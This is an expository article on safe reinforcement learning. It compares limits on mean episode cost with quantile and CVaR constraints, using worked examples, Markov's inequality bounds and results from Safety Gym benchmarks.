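# Quantile constraints and expectation constraints in safe reinforcement learning

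## Constrained reinforcement learning and the distribution of episode cost

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to increase the total reward it receives for its actions. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, which measures harm or rule-breaking, and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward while keeping the cost within a limit. The total cost varies from one run of a task to the next, so the limit has to apply to some statistic of that cost. Most researchers limit the average. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) instead limits a quantile, which caps the share of runs whose cost exceeds the limit.

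### A robot among hazards

In one example task, a small robot has to drive across a flat floor into a goal circle, after which a new goal appears somewhere else. The robot should stay out of other circles on the floor, called hazards. At every time step, its sensors measure the state of its surroundings, and it takes an action, such as turning, speeding up or slowing down. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. An *episode* is one run of the task, from the start to the time limit.

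Each step t yields a reward rₜ for progress towards the goal and a cost cₜ, which is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, R, and the sum of the costs is the *episode cost*, C. Even for a trained policy, C varies between episodes because the hazards are in different places, the policy picks some of its actions at random, and the robot does not always end up where its action should have taken it. C is therefore a random variable, and the high-cost end of its distribution is called the *tail*.

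The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treated a controller with several objectives at once, such as short delays and high throughput, which minimises one cost while inequality constraints hold the others down. In reinforcement learning the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) usually takes this form:

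maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here E is the mean over all episodes the policy could produce, and d is the *budget*. The second half of the line is the *expectation constraint*.

Instead of setting a cost budget, a designer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each step in a hazard. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued against this because nobody can work out before training which penalty produces a given level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to drive through hazards, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. The designer can state a budget in advance. Critics of constraints reply that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake there makes the agent unsafe. Ray and colleagues accept that costs need specifying, but expect the methods that learn rewards from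 human data to work for costs too. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) was already the de facto standard when they wrote, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it.

Many formulas multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, so that later costs count for less. Because costs are never negative, the discounted sum is at most the plain sum, and a budget of 25 is a looser limit on the discounted sum than on the plain one. This difference confuses readers who compare papers. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a common mixture in which training uses discounted costs and evaluation uses the plain sum.

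### Mean, quantile and CVaR on ten episodes

Suppose the budget is 25 and the robot has driven ten episodes. Their costs, in order of size, are

0, 0, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 20, 40, 90.

If we treat the ten episodes as the whole distribution, the mean cost is 190/10 = 19, so the expectation constraint holds. Two of the episodes still went over budget, so the *violation probability*, P(C > d), is 0.2.

A quantile is the level that a chosen share of episodes does not exceed. *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) defines the u-quantile q(u) as the smallest x for which P(C ≤ x) ≥ u. If a share ε of episodes may exceed the budget, the relevant quantile is q(1−ε). For ε = 0.2, eight of the ten episodes have to lie at or below the quantile, so it equals the eighth cost in the list, which is 20. Banks call this quantity value at risk (VaR), and a 1996 amendment to the Basle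 accord used it to set their capital requirements for market risk.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst ε fraction of episodes. For ε = 0.2, these are the last two episodes in the list, and their average cost is 65. CVaR also comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* presents a method for choosing portfolios based on it.

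| Quantity | Formula | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[C] | 19 | 19 |
| Quantile (VaR) | q(1−ε) = smallest x with P(C ≤ x) ≥ 1−ε | 20 | 40 |
| CVaR | (1/ε) · ∫ q(u) du, u from 1−ε to 1 | 65 | 90 |

With d = 25, these episodes satisfy limits on the mean and the 0.8-quantile, but violate a limit on the 0.9-quantile and a CVaR limit at either ε. CVaR is never smaller than the quantile at the same ε, so a policy that keeps its CVaR at or below d also keeps its quantile at or below d. CVaR also depends on how bad the worst episodes are, which is the main argument for preferring it.

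Jung and colleagues define CVaR as the mean of C given that C is at least q(1−ε). On the list above, with ε = 0.2, that condition also includes the episode that cost exactly 20, which lowers the answer from 65 to 50. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR), found that most definitions agree when losses are continuous but may differ when the distribution has jumps. Jung and colleagues assume a continuous distribution in their theory, so the problem arises only in applications such as a robot whose costs are whole numbers. The integral in the table handles jumps, as well as values of ε that don't correspond to a whole number of episodes. For ε = 0.15, it averages the worst one and a half episodes, which gives (90 + ½ · 40)/1.5, or about 73.

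The *quantile constraint*, q(1−ε) ≤ d, is the same requirement as a violation probability of at most ε. The proof takes one line in each direction:

- If q(1−ε) ≤ d, then P(C ≤ d) ≥ P(C ≤ q(1−ε)) ≥ 1−ε, and so P(C > d) ≤ ε.
- If P(C > d) ≤ ε, then P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1−ε, so d is one of the values x among which q(1−ε) is the smallest, and q(1−ε) ≤ d.

The first line relies on a lemma from Li, Zhong and Brandeau: the probability that the cost is at or below its quantile is at least 1−ε. The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution. Jung and colleagues, who call P(C > d) the *outage probability*, start from this equivalence because they found it too hard to build a training objective directly from the probability. The quantile is in the same units as the budget, so the gap between the two can measure how far a policy is from compliance.

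### Why the mean became the standard

Researchers use expectation constraints mostly because they are convenient. Li, Ruan and Geng (2024) point out in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an expectation constraint has the same mathematical form as the objective. Methods developed for reward therefore work for cost without changes.

That machinery relies on the fact that the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. If the robot has a 2% chance of being in a hazard at each of 1,000 steps, the expected episode cost is 20, however the steps depend on one another. Quantiles do not add in this way. Suppose each of two independent steps has an 8% chance of a cost of 1 and otherwise costs nothing. The 0.9-quantile of each step's cost is 0, but the 0.9-quantile of their sum is 1, because the chance that both steps are free of cost is only 0.92², or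 about 85%.

Because means add, they obey a Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Write J(s) for the expected cost still to come from state s, c for the cost of the next step and s′ for the state after it. Then

J(s) = E[c + J(s′)],

with a factor γ before J(s′) if later costs count for less. A learning program can use this to correct its estimate after every step, without waiting for the episode to end.

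No such equation exists for a quantile, as the median (the 0.5-quantile) shows. Suppose the robot turns left or right at a junction with equal probability, and the median remaining cost is 0 on the left and 10 on the right. The median at the junction still depends on how costs are distributed on each route. If the left route always costs 0, and the right route costs 10 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, then 70% of all runs cost 0 and the median is 0. If instead the right route always costs 10, and the left route costs 0 in 60% of cases and 10 in the rest, then 70% of all runs cost 10 and the median is 10.

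Tracking a few more statistics along with the median does not fix this. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, showed that within a wide class of statistics, the only ones Bellman updates can learn exactly are moments, such as the mean and the mean of the square. Cho, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Bellman Unbiasedness*, proved that adding any finite set of statistics still does not let these updates learn quantiles exactly. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) lists CVaR, along with quantiles, among the measures that do not belong to any known finite set of statistics that Bellman updates can learn exactly.

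These results concern the ordinary state, and adding a summary of what has happened so far can get around them. A robot that has already used 24 of its budget of 25 may need to behave differently from a robot at the same spot that has used none. Li, Zhong and Brandeau showed that dynamic programming (the step-by-step calculation that Bellman equations permit) can optimise a quantile once the state includes such a summary. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) extends the idea to many other objectives with an added statistic called "stock". Adding this information increases the number of states to learn about.

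Mean cost can also be controlled with the same policy gradient method used for reward. A policy gradient is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to increase an expected sum. The policy gradient theorem computes it from *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse an action turns out than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Under an expectation constraint, each action has a reward advantage and a cost advantage, and the program subtracts a multiple of the cost advantage from the reward advantage. The theorem does not apply to a quantile, because a quantile is not an expected sum of step costs, and methods for training under a quantile constraint are largely ways to work around this.

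### Lagrangian training, trust regions and distributional critics

The multiple in that subtraction is the *Lagrange multiplier*, λ. Lagrangian training replaces the constrained problem with a single expression,

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and alternates between two moves. The policy changes so as to raise the expression, and λ changes by a small step in proportion to E[C] − d, stopping at zero. While the mean cost is over budget λ grows, and cost weighs more heavily in the next policy update; once the mean is under budget λ shrinks. Tetteh and Fleming caution that with neural networks this is a way of searching for a compliant policy and carries no guarantee that even the mean will end up within budget.

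A *trust region* limits how far one update may move the policy. The data for each update come from episodes run with the current policy, so they are unreliable for evaluating a policy that behaves very differently. Trust-region methods therefore cap the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm from 2017, solves for the best update subject to both this cap and the cost constraint, and recalculates its penalty for each update.

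Both techniques use a *critic*, a learned model that predicts the reward or cost still to come from a given state and action. An ordinary critic predicts only the mean, while a *distributional critic* predicts the whole distribution. The distribution does satisfy a Bellman equation, in which the cost still to come has the same distribution as the next step's cost plus the cost to come after it. Programs have to approximate the distribution because a computer can't store an arbitrary one, and Rowland and colleagues describe the two usual ways to do this. A categorical critic learns a probability for each cost value on a fixed grid. A quantile critic learns K cost values, at the fixed probability levels 1/(2K), 3/(2K) and so on up to (2K−1)/(2K).

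Such a critic gives an approximate quantile directly, and averaging its highest values gives an approximate CVaR. In a test on a short chain of states, Rowland and colleagues found that the categorical version overestimated the variance. A quantile critic with 32 values, the number Tetteh and Fleming used in one of their experiments, has its highest value at level 63/64, or about 0.984, so it doesn't learn the 0.99 quantile needed for a limit at ε = 0.01. The critic also usually predicts the discounted cost from a given state and action onwards, whereas the budget applies to the undiscounted total for a whole episode.

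### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

The robot among hazards comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues designed for comparing constrained algorithms. It has three robots: Point, which turns and moves on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each can do three tasks: reach goals, press the right buttons, or push a box to a goal. Besides hazards, the floor may hold fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Level 0 has none of these, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. The name "PointGoal1" means the Point robot, the Goal task and level 1. By default, an unsafe step has a cost of 1. The software generates a new layout for every episode, which keeps a robot from memorising a route and is one reason episode costs vary.

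In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite after support ended for the software linking it to its physics simulator. They added robots, tasks with cameras or several agents, and velocity tasks, in which a simulated body is rewarded for running but must stay within a speed limit. In the original benchmark, Ray and colleagues leave the form of the constraint and the budget to the user. Tetteh and Fleming use episodes of at most 1,000 steps and a budget of d = 25. If only one kind of violation can occur at a time, that budget allows the robot to be in violation for 2.5% of a full-length episode.

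Ray and colleagues scored algorithms on average return, average episode cost and the average cost per step throughout training. They divided each algorithm's scores by those of PPO, an unconstrained algorithm, and averaged the results over the 18 tasks with unsafe elements. They measured constraint violation as the amount by which the mean episode cost exceeds the budget. The two Lagrangian algorithms cut the violation to about 2 or 3% of PPO's and kept between a quarter and a third of its return. CPO kept 78% of the return but also 59% of the violation. The ten episodes listed earlier, two of them over budget and one at 90, would count as zero violation because their mean cost is within the budget.

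## Working out what a limit on the mean guarantees

A policy can keep its mean episode cost within the budget of 25 and still exceed the budget in nearly every episode. If the cost is 26 in 25 of every 26 episodes and 0 in the other, the mean is exactly 25 and the violation probability is about 96%. A policy that costs exactly 25 in every episode has the same mean and never exceeds the budget.

A limit on the mean also allows very bad single episodes. A robot that spends all 1,000 steps of an episode in a hazard has an episode cost of 1,000. It could do this in one episode out of 40, avoid hazards in the other 39, and still have a mean cost of 25.

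Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can satisfy a mean limit even if every episode contains a violation. They count an episode as safe only if the system never leaves a set of safe states, so the policy with a cost of 25 in every episode has no safe episodes. They consider mean limits often unsuitable for applications such as self-driving cars, where even one collision is unacceptable.

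### From the mean to a violation probability

Markov's inequality gives the general relation between the mean and the violation probability. It needs only one assumption, that C is never negative. Every episode over budget then adds more than d to the average and every other episode adds at least 0, so E[C] is at least d · P(C > d). Dividing by d gives

P(C > d) ≤ E[C]/d.

With a mean of 10 and a budget of 25, at most 40% of episodes can exceed the budget. When the mean equals the budget, the bound is 100%, which is true of any probability.

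Tetteh and Fleming give an example in which 90 of 100 episodes cost nothing and the other ten cost 100 each, for a mean of 10. Only 10% of episodes exceed the budget of 25, well below the 40% that Markov's inequality permits, but each of those costs four times the budget. The update to the Lagrange multiplier λ depends only on the mean, so it would be the same for a policy that costs exactly 10 in every episode.

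Some theorems guarantee that a policy satisfies its expectation constraint "with high probability". *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, proves that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, for a small δ, every policy run during training has an expected cost within budget. The probability refers to chance in the training process, such as which data the robot happens to collect, though it is easy to misread as a statement about episodes. Even when every policy's expected cost is within budget, single episodes can still exceed d, as the paper states.

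### Lowering the limit to εd

A designer can also use Markov's inequality to choose a mean limit that keeps the violation probability at or below a target ε. If the mean cost is at most εd, the violation probability is at most εd/d = ε. With a budget of d = 25, the mean limit would be 2.5 for at most 10% of episodes to go over budget, and 0.25 for at most 1%.

The same limit keeps CVaR within the budget. No quantile of C is negative, so extending the integral that defines CVaR down to 0 can only make it larger. The integral over all quantiles is the mean, so

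If the cost C is nonnegative, with quantile function q, and its mean satisfies E[C] ≤ εd, then the average cost over the worst ε fraction of outcomes (the CVaR) is at most d: CVaR = (1/ε) · ∫ q(u) du (u from 1−ε to 1) ≤ (1/ε) · ∫ q(u) du (u from 0 to 1) = E[C]/ε ≤ d. The first inequality holds because q is nonnegative, so integrating over the whole range can't give a smaller value.

The average cost in the worst tenth of episodes is at most ten times the overall mean. It reaches that limit when those episodes account for all of the cost.

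A looser limit on the mean would secure neither guarantee. If the mean were allowed to be slightly above εd, a policy could incur a cost just over d in slightly more than a share ε of its episodes and no cost in the rest. The violation probability would then exceed ε, and CVaR would exceed d.

Researchers have used this technique for some time, mostly for tasks in which a single unsafe step counts as a violation. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a 2015 method from control theory that limits the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, because the probability of ever entering one is hard to handle directly. By Markov's inequality with a threshold of one step, that probability is at most the expected number. Chen and colleagues express the same rule as a share of time. In an episode of N steps, the average share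 of unsafe steps must be at most ε/N, which is one step in 10,000 when N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1.

The limit on the mean also excludes many policies that would meet the violation limit. A policy with a cost of 20 in every episode never exceeds a budget of 25, but its mean is eight times the limit of 2.5. A policy could even have a cost of 25 in 90% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 10%, giving it a violation probability of 0.1 and a mean of 122.5. No policy with a higher mean can meet the 10% limit in a 1,000-step task where the cost of each step is at most 1. A mean between 2.5 and 122.5 is therefore little help in determining whether a policy complies. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) state in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a well-chosen limit on expected cost can imply a probability limit, but that the two are not equivalent.

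How much reward does the stricter limit give up? Chen and colleagues prove a bound for the case where any unsafe step is a violation. Write V for the best mean return under the probability limit and V′ for the best under the tightened mean limit. Then

V′ ≤ V ≤ V′ + λ · ε · (N−1)/N,

where λ is the optimal multiplier of the tightened problem. The left-hand inequality holds because every policy that meets the tightened limit also meets the probability limit. For the right-hand one, suppose a policy is unsafe in at most a share ε of its episodes. Even if it is unsafe at every step of those episodes, its average share of unsafe steps is at most ε. V is therefore no higher than the best return under a mean limit of ε, which is looser than ε/N by ε(N−1)/N. The multiplier is the rate at which return grows as the limit loosens, so λ times that difference is the most that the designer can lose.

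For long episodes, the loss is at most about λε. A small ε does not necessarily make this bound small, because λ also depends on ε. λ is high when the constraint is hard to satisfy, which is when a designer would most like to know that the loss is small. The proof also assumes that the policy can represent any rule for choosing actions, but a large neural network can do this only approximately.

### How training uses up the budget

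Reward and cost usually conflict. For example, when the quickest way to the goal leads through a hazard, a robot that takes detours reaches fewer goals. In such a task, a policy whose mean cost is below the budget d could earn more reward by taking a few more risks, so the best policy under an expectation constraint has a mean cost of exactly d. Lagrangian training moves the mean cost towards d because it lowers λ whenever the mean is under budget.

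When the mean cost equals the budget, the violation probability is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the mean. For a continuous, symmetric distribution, this share is 50%. Episode costs are often skewed, with many low values and a few high ones. An exponential distribution is skewed this way, and the share above its mean is 1/e, or about 37%. The table compares six policies with a mean cost of 25.

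| Distribution of C | Violation probability for d = 25 | CVaR for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 0% | 25 |
| 26 in 25 of 26 episodes, otherwise 0 | 96% | 26 |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 50 | 50% | 47.5 |
| Exponential | 37% | 83 |
| 100 in a quarter of episodes, otherwise 0 | 25% | 100 |
| 1,000 in 2.5% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 2.5% | 250 |

Apart from the first row, violations are more severe when they are rarer. This is partly unavoidable, because the same average cost has to come from fewer episodes.

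A designer who knows the shape of the cost distribution can choose a less strict target than εd. If the cost is exponential with mean m, the violation probability is e^(−25/m), which is at most 10% when m is at most 25/ln 10, or about 10.9. That is more than four times the limit of 2.5 from Markov's inequality. Cantelli's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the mean, gives a limit in between. Any such calculation may stop holding once the designer retrains the policy for the new target, because the retrained policy may have a differently shaped cost distribution.

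### An example in which the best policy gambles

The violations so far could look like an accident of the distribution. In the following example, the expectation constraint itself makes them worthwhile. A robot can take one of two routes in each episode. The safe route has a return of 1 and a cost of 0, and the risky route has a return of 10 and a cost of 100. The budget is again 25. If the robot takes the risky route with probability p, then

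E[R] = 1 + 9p and E[C] = 100p.

The mean return grows with p, so the best policy sets p to 0.25, the largest value the constraint permits. Its mean return is 3.25, and a quarter of its episodes have a cost of four times the budget.

Without the risky route, the return would be 1. The additional 2.25 comes entirely from episodes that exceed the budget. Three safe episodes each stay 25 units below the budget, which offsets the 75 units by which one risky episode exceeds it. Better training would not remove the violations, because a policy that sometimes takes the risky route is the correct solution to the problem the designer posed.

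Lagrangian training values an episode at its return minus a multiplier λ times its cost. This value is 1 for the safe route and 10 − 100λ for the risky one, so the two are equal at λ = 0.09. The best policy always takes the risky route when λ is lower and the safe route when λ is higher. Training can therefore swing between the two while the long-run average cost appears to meet the limit, and the final policy may be one that always takes the risky route, with a mean cost of 100.

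Lowering the mean limit to εd, with ε = 0.1, reduces the gambling but does not end it. The limit is then 2.5, so the robot takes the risky route in 2.5% of episodes, and the mean return falls to 1.225. The designer was willing to accept violations in 10% of episodes, which a quantile constraint would permit. The mean limit allows only a quarter as many because each violation here has a cost of 100, whereas the 10% bound from Markov's inequality also covers violations with costs barely above 25.

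### When the lower mean has the longer tail

Randomness in the environment can produce the same conflict even when the policy does not choose actions at random. Jung and colleagues describe a car that can reach its goal by two paths with different cost distributions. Path 1 has the lower mean cost but a longer tail of high costs. If a cost above 10 would be catastrophic, path 1 is more dangerous, yet a comparison of means favours it.

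Jung and colleagues draw the two distributions as curves without giving a formula, but simple numbers reproduce the effect. Suppose path 1 has a cost of 4 in nine drives out of ten and 20 in the tenth, for a mean of 5.6, while path 2 always has a cost of 7. Only path 1 can exceed 10, but both paths satisfy a mean limit of 10. A cautious designer might lower the limit to 6, which would rule out path 2 and leave only the path that causes catastrophes. The rule from Markov's inequality avoids this mistake because, for ε = 0.05, it sets the mean limit at 0.5, which rules out both paths. But then the car has no permitted way to the goal, even though path 2 is acceptable.

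A moderate cut in the mean budget is therefore an unreliable way to reduce violations. It will help in many tasks, because a more careful policy lowers the whole distribution of costs. But a limit on the mean guarantees a violation probability of at most ε only if the limit is εd or lower.

### A baseline that met its mean limit

Jung and colleagues tested how a mean-constrained policy behaves on three tasks based on Safety Gym. Rewards and costs work as they do for the robot among hazards, with a bonus of 1 for each goal reached. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the budget is 15.

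The tasks differ in how much varies between and within episodes:

- SimpleButtonEnv has three hazards and two buttons in fixed positions. The robot has to press the buttons alternately, and whichever is not the current goal counts as an obstacle. Only the robot's starting position is random.
- DynamicEnv has three hazards. Their positions are random, and so is the position of each new goal.
- GremlinEnv has five hazards and three gremlins, which move in circles.

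The baseline was PPO-Lagrangian, which trains a policy with the PPO algorithm and a Lagrange multiplier on the mean cost. Jung and colleagues trained it ten times, changing only the random seed, and tracked the share of the latest 100 episodes that went over budget. The mean cost settled close to 15, as designed. About 35% of episodes exceeded the budget, and slightly fewer did in GremlinEnv. That is near the 37% expected from an exponential distribution, although a single percentage can't establish the distribution's shape. PPO-Lagrangian also had the highest return of the methods compared, as one would expect if the additional violations increased reward.

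Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same three tasks, with the same budget and five seeds. They too found that PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost stayed around 15. The 0.9-quantile of its cost was far above 15, and fewer than 70% of its episodes were safe.

The two results agree, but they are not fully independent, because both studies used the same tasks and took their baseline from the same software library. The second study therefore mainly confirms that the first is repeatable. The exact percentage also depends on the tasks. When the mean equals the budget, the arithmetic above allows anything from 0 to over 90%, and a different layout of hazards could give a different figure.

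Both groups were also proposing their own quantile methods, which should do well on violation probability. PPO-Lagrangian's target for the mean was the full budget of 15, and nothing in its training required violations to be rare. The results show how often violations occur with that target, but not how well the same algorithm would have done with a lower one.

### Training with a lower mean target

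Tetteh and Fleming tested whether lowering the target for the mean kept CVaR for ε = 0.1 within the original budget of 25. They trained PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the SAC algorithm, with targets of 25, 10 and 5 on two of Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

SAC-Lagrangian met this CVaR limit with a target of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper. PPO-Lagrangian met it on Hopper with a target of 5, but did not meet it on HalfCheetah with any of the three targets. Markov's inequality would have required a target of 2.5, so targets two or four times as high were enough in the three successful cases.

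Every guarantee in this section depends on the policy's actual mean cost, which can be far above the target set in training. When Tetteh and Fleming trained PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah with the ordinary target of 25, its mean cost over three seeds was 548. A designer who relies on the εd rule therefore has to measure the mean cost of the finished policy.

The effect on reward varied between the tasks. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian with a target of 10 had a return of 1,693, against 2,868 for a method with a distributional critic that also met the CVaR limit. On Hopper, the two Lagrangian policies with lower targets scored 1,000 and 1,319, and the distributional method scored 877. These comparisons are rough because the lower targets had one seed each and the distributional method had three. Still, they show that a designer may get a safe tail from an ordinary mean-constrained algorithm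 with a modest loss of reward, and that trying this first takes little effort.

### Costs for which the mean is the right measure

For some costs, such as the electricity that warehouse robots use or the wear that adds up until a gearbox needs replacing, the operator cares about the average. One expensive episode does little harm because cheaper ones make up for it over many episodes. If the mean cost per episode is 25 and the standard deviation is 50, the total over 1,000 independent episodes has a mean of 25,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,600, or 6% of the mean. A limit on how many episodes exceed 25 would make the robots give up reward to avoid individual expensive episodes that don't matter to the operator.

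Whether a cost averages out depends on what the operator does with it, so the same physical quantity can average out in one use and not in another. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates a cumulative constraint on energy with an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The car's electricity bill averages out over a year, so a mean limit would suit it. But charge left over from yesterday's short drive doesn't help a driver who runs out today, so a limit on the probability of running out would suit the battery.

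The mean also depends on how severe violations are. If the risky route in the earlier example cost 1,000 instead of 100, the expectation constraint would cut its use from 25% of episodes to 2.5%. A limit on the violation probability would allow the same use as before, because episodes that cost 26 and 1,000 each count as one violation. A mean limit of 25 also keeps the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes to at most 250, by the same calculation that gave the εd rule. A quantile constraint with ε = 0.1 allows that average to reach 1,000, the highest possible cost of a 1,000-step episode.

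In some tasks, the choice between an expectation constraint and a quantile constraint makes no difference. If a crash costs 1, ends the episode, and is the only source of cost, then C is 0 or 1 and its mean is the probability of a crash. A mean limit of 0.01 then permits a crash in at most 1% of episodes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves this equivalence for discounted costs. There, discounting acts as a chance that the episode stops at each step, so the probability of staying safe is an average over episodes of different lengths.

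The same idea works for any budget if the designer redefines the cost. The new cost, assigned once at the end of the episode, is 1 if C exceeds d and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the violation probability, so limiting the mean to ε limits that probability to ε, as the designer wanted. Mestres and colleagues, who train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, write their probability limits in this form. However, the new cost ignores how far C exceeds d. It also depends on the whole episode, so the best action again depends on how much of the budget the robot has already used.

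## Finding out whether violations gather in a few episodes

When a policy goes over budget in some episodes, the right response depends on how the cost is spread across episodes. If one episode in ten accounts for nearly all of the cost, those episodes probably have something in common that the designer can fix. If most episodes run somewhat over budget, the problem is general, and the policy needs a stricter limit or more training.

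The ratio of CVaR to mean cost measures this spread. For ε = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes contributes 0.1 · CVaR to the mean, so the ratio divided by ten is that tenth's share of the total cost. Of the ten episodes listed earlier, the worst cost 90 and the mean was 19. The ratio is 4.7, and a single episode accounts for 47% of the cost. The ratio is 1 when all episodes cost the same, and 10 when the worst tenth accounts for everything. The same two numbers also give the average cost of the remaining 90% of episodes,

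(E[C] − 0.1 · CVaR)/0.9,

which is about 11 for the list.

### Hard layouts and moving obstacles

In most layouts that Safety-Gymnasium generates, the robot can find a clear path to the goal, but in a few, hazards may surround the goal or the robot's starting position. A policy that incurs a cost of 5 in 95% of layouts and 400 in the rest would have a mean cost of 24.75 and a CVaR of 202.5 for ε = 0.1. A hard situation can also arise partway through an episode, when the next goal appears in an awkward place.

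A hard layout stays costly when the evaluator runs it again. Simulators can recreate a layout from its random seed. Tetteh and Fleming, for example, gave test episode i the seed 1000 + i, so different policies for the same task started from the same layouts. If the same seeds are expensive for several policies, the layouts are probably to blame. With repeated runs of each layout, an evaluator can also split the variance of the episode cost into two parts:

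Var(C) = Var(E[C | layout]) + E[Var(C | layout)].

The first term is large when some layouts are reliably worse than others, and the second comes from everything that varies between runs of the same layout.

Moving obstacles mainly add to the second term. A robot touches a gremlin only if both reach the same place at the same time, so a delay of a few steps can turn an episode with no cost into one with a high cost. When moving obstacles cause the variation, repeated runs of the same layout therefore have very different costs.

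The evidence that moving obstacles concentrate cost in a few episodes is weak. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) trained SAC-Lagrangian on shortened versions of PointGoal1, which has static obstacles, and PointButton1, which has both static and moving ones. By their figures, the worst quarter of episodes accounted for 50% of the cost in PointGoal1 and 46% in PointButton1. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of movement.

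### Getting stuck

If a robot drives into a hazard early in a 1,000-step episode and fails to leave, that one mistake can add several hundred to the episode's cost. In the version of PointGoal2 that *SPiDR* (2025) uses, a vase that moves too fast after a collision also adds to the cost, so a single bump may keep adding to it while the vase slides.

A long unbroken run of unsafe steps is a sign that the agent is stuck. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, divide the length of the longest such run by the length of the episode. Their example compares two paths with similar total costs, where the longest unsafe run is 8 steps on one and 3 on the other.

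The measure is meant to judge safety during training, so it takes the highest value in each batch of episodes and averages these over the worst tenth of batches. In the last third of training on PointGoal1, the result was 0.10 for SAC-Lagrangian and 0.34 for WCSAC, an algorithm that constrains CVaR. In a 1,000-step episode, 0.34 means 340 unsafe steps in a row. WCSAC's final policies had a lower mean cost than SAC-Lagrangian's (42 against 57) but also a lower return (−5 against 26). The long unsafe runs and low return would fit a robot that often sits in a hazard. Both algorithms collected one episode per batch. Other algorithms collected ten or more, which raises their values because the highest value among ten episodes tends to exceed the value from one.

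### Switching between safe and unsafe behaviour

In the earlier example with a safe and a risky route, Lagrangian training could swing between the two as λ crossed 0.09. Researchers track such swings by adding up E[C] − d for the policy used in each training episode. If negative terms count, a very safe policy in one episode offsets an unsafe policy in another. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, call this a "cancellation of errors" and do not consider it safe in practice.

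The alternative is to add up only the positive terms. In simulations from *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), the average error of a standard Lagrangian algorithm shrank during training, but the algorithm kept returning to policies that broke the constraint, so the sum of positive terms kept growing in proportion to the number of episodes. An evaluator can detect this switching by testing several policies saved late in training, since the last one may either satisfy the constraint or break it.

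A single trained policy can also produce distinct groups of low-cost and high-cost episodes. Tetteh and Fleming ran 200 test episodes with one SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah. The costs formed two clusters, and 85 episodes had costs above 250, ten times the budget. The policy always took its mean action, so randomness in its choices can't explain the clusters. The likely cause is differences in the starting state.

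On PointButton1, the costs of another SAC-Lagrangian policy were more spread out, and only 6 of 200 episodes had a cost above 250. Extreme costs were therefore much rarer than on HalfCheetah, where they occurred in 43% of episodes. Two clusters on a plot suggest that a policy has two modes, but the evaluator still has to count the episodes in each to learn how often extreme costs occur.

Averages over several training runs can hide the same kind of split. Eckel and colleagues built a small task with a forbidden region and a cost budget of 5. On one version, WCSAC's mean cost over three runs was about 3.5, which is within the budget. But the agent ignored the forbidden region in some runs and ended with a cost of 0 in the others, so at least one run must have had a mean cost above 5.

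### Rare events with a large cost

A rare event can produce a large cost in a single step. McCarthy and colleagues used a maze with a short route past a guard post and a longer route around it. A guard is present in 10% or 15% of episodes, depending on the setting, and the agent can't observe whether one is there. The budget is 5, and passing the post costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, while the long route always costs 4.

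The mean cost of the short route is 0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · 20 = 3.8 at the lower guard probability and 4.7 at the higher one. Both are below the budget of 5, so an expectation constraint permits the route. SAC-Lagrangian learned the short route in all ten training runs at each setting, and every episode with a guard had a cost of 20, four times the budget.

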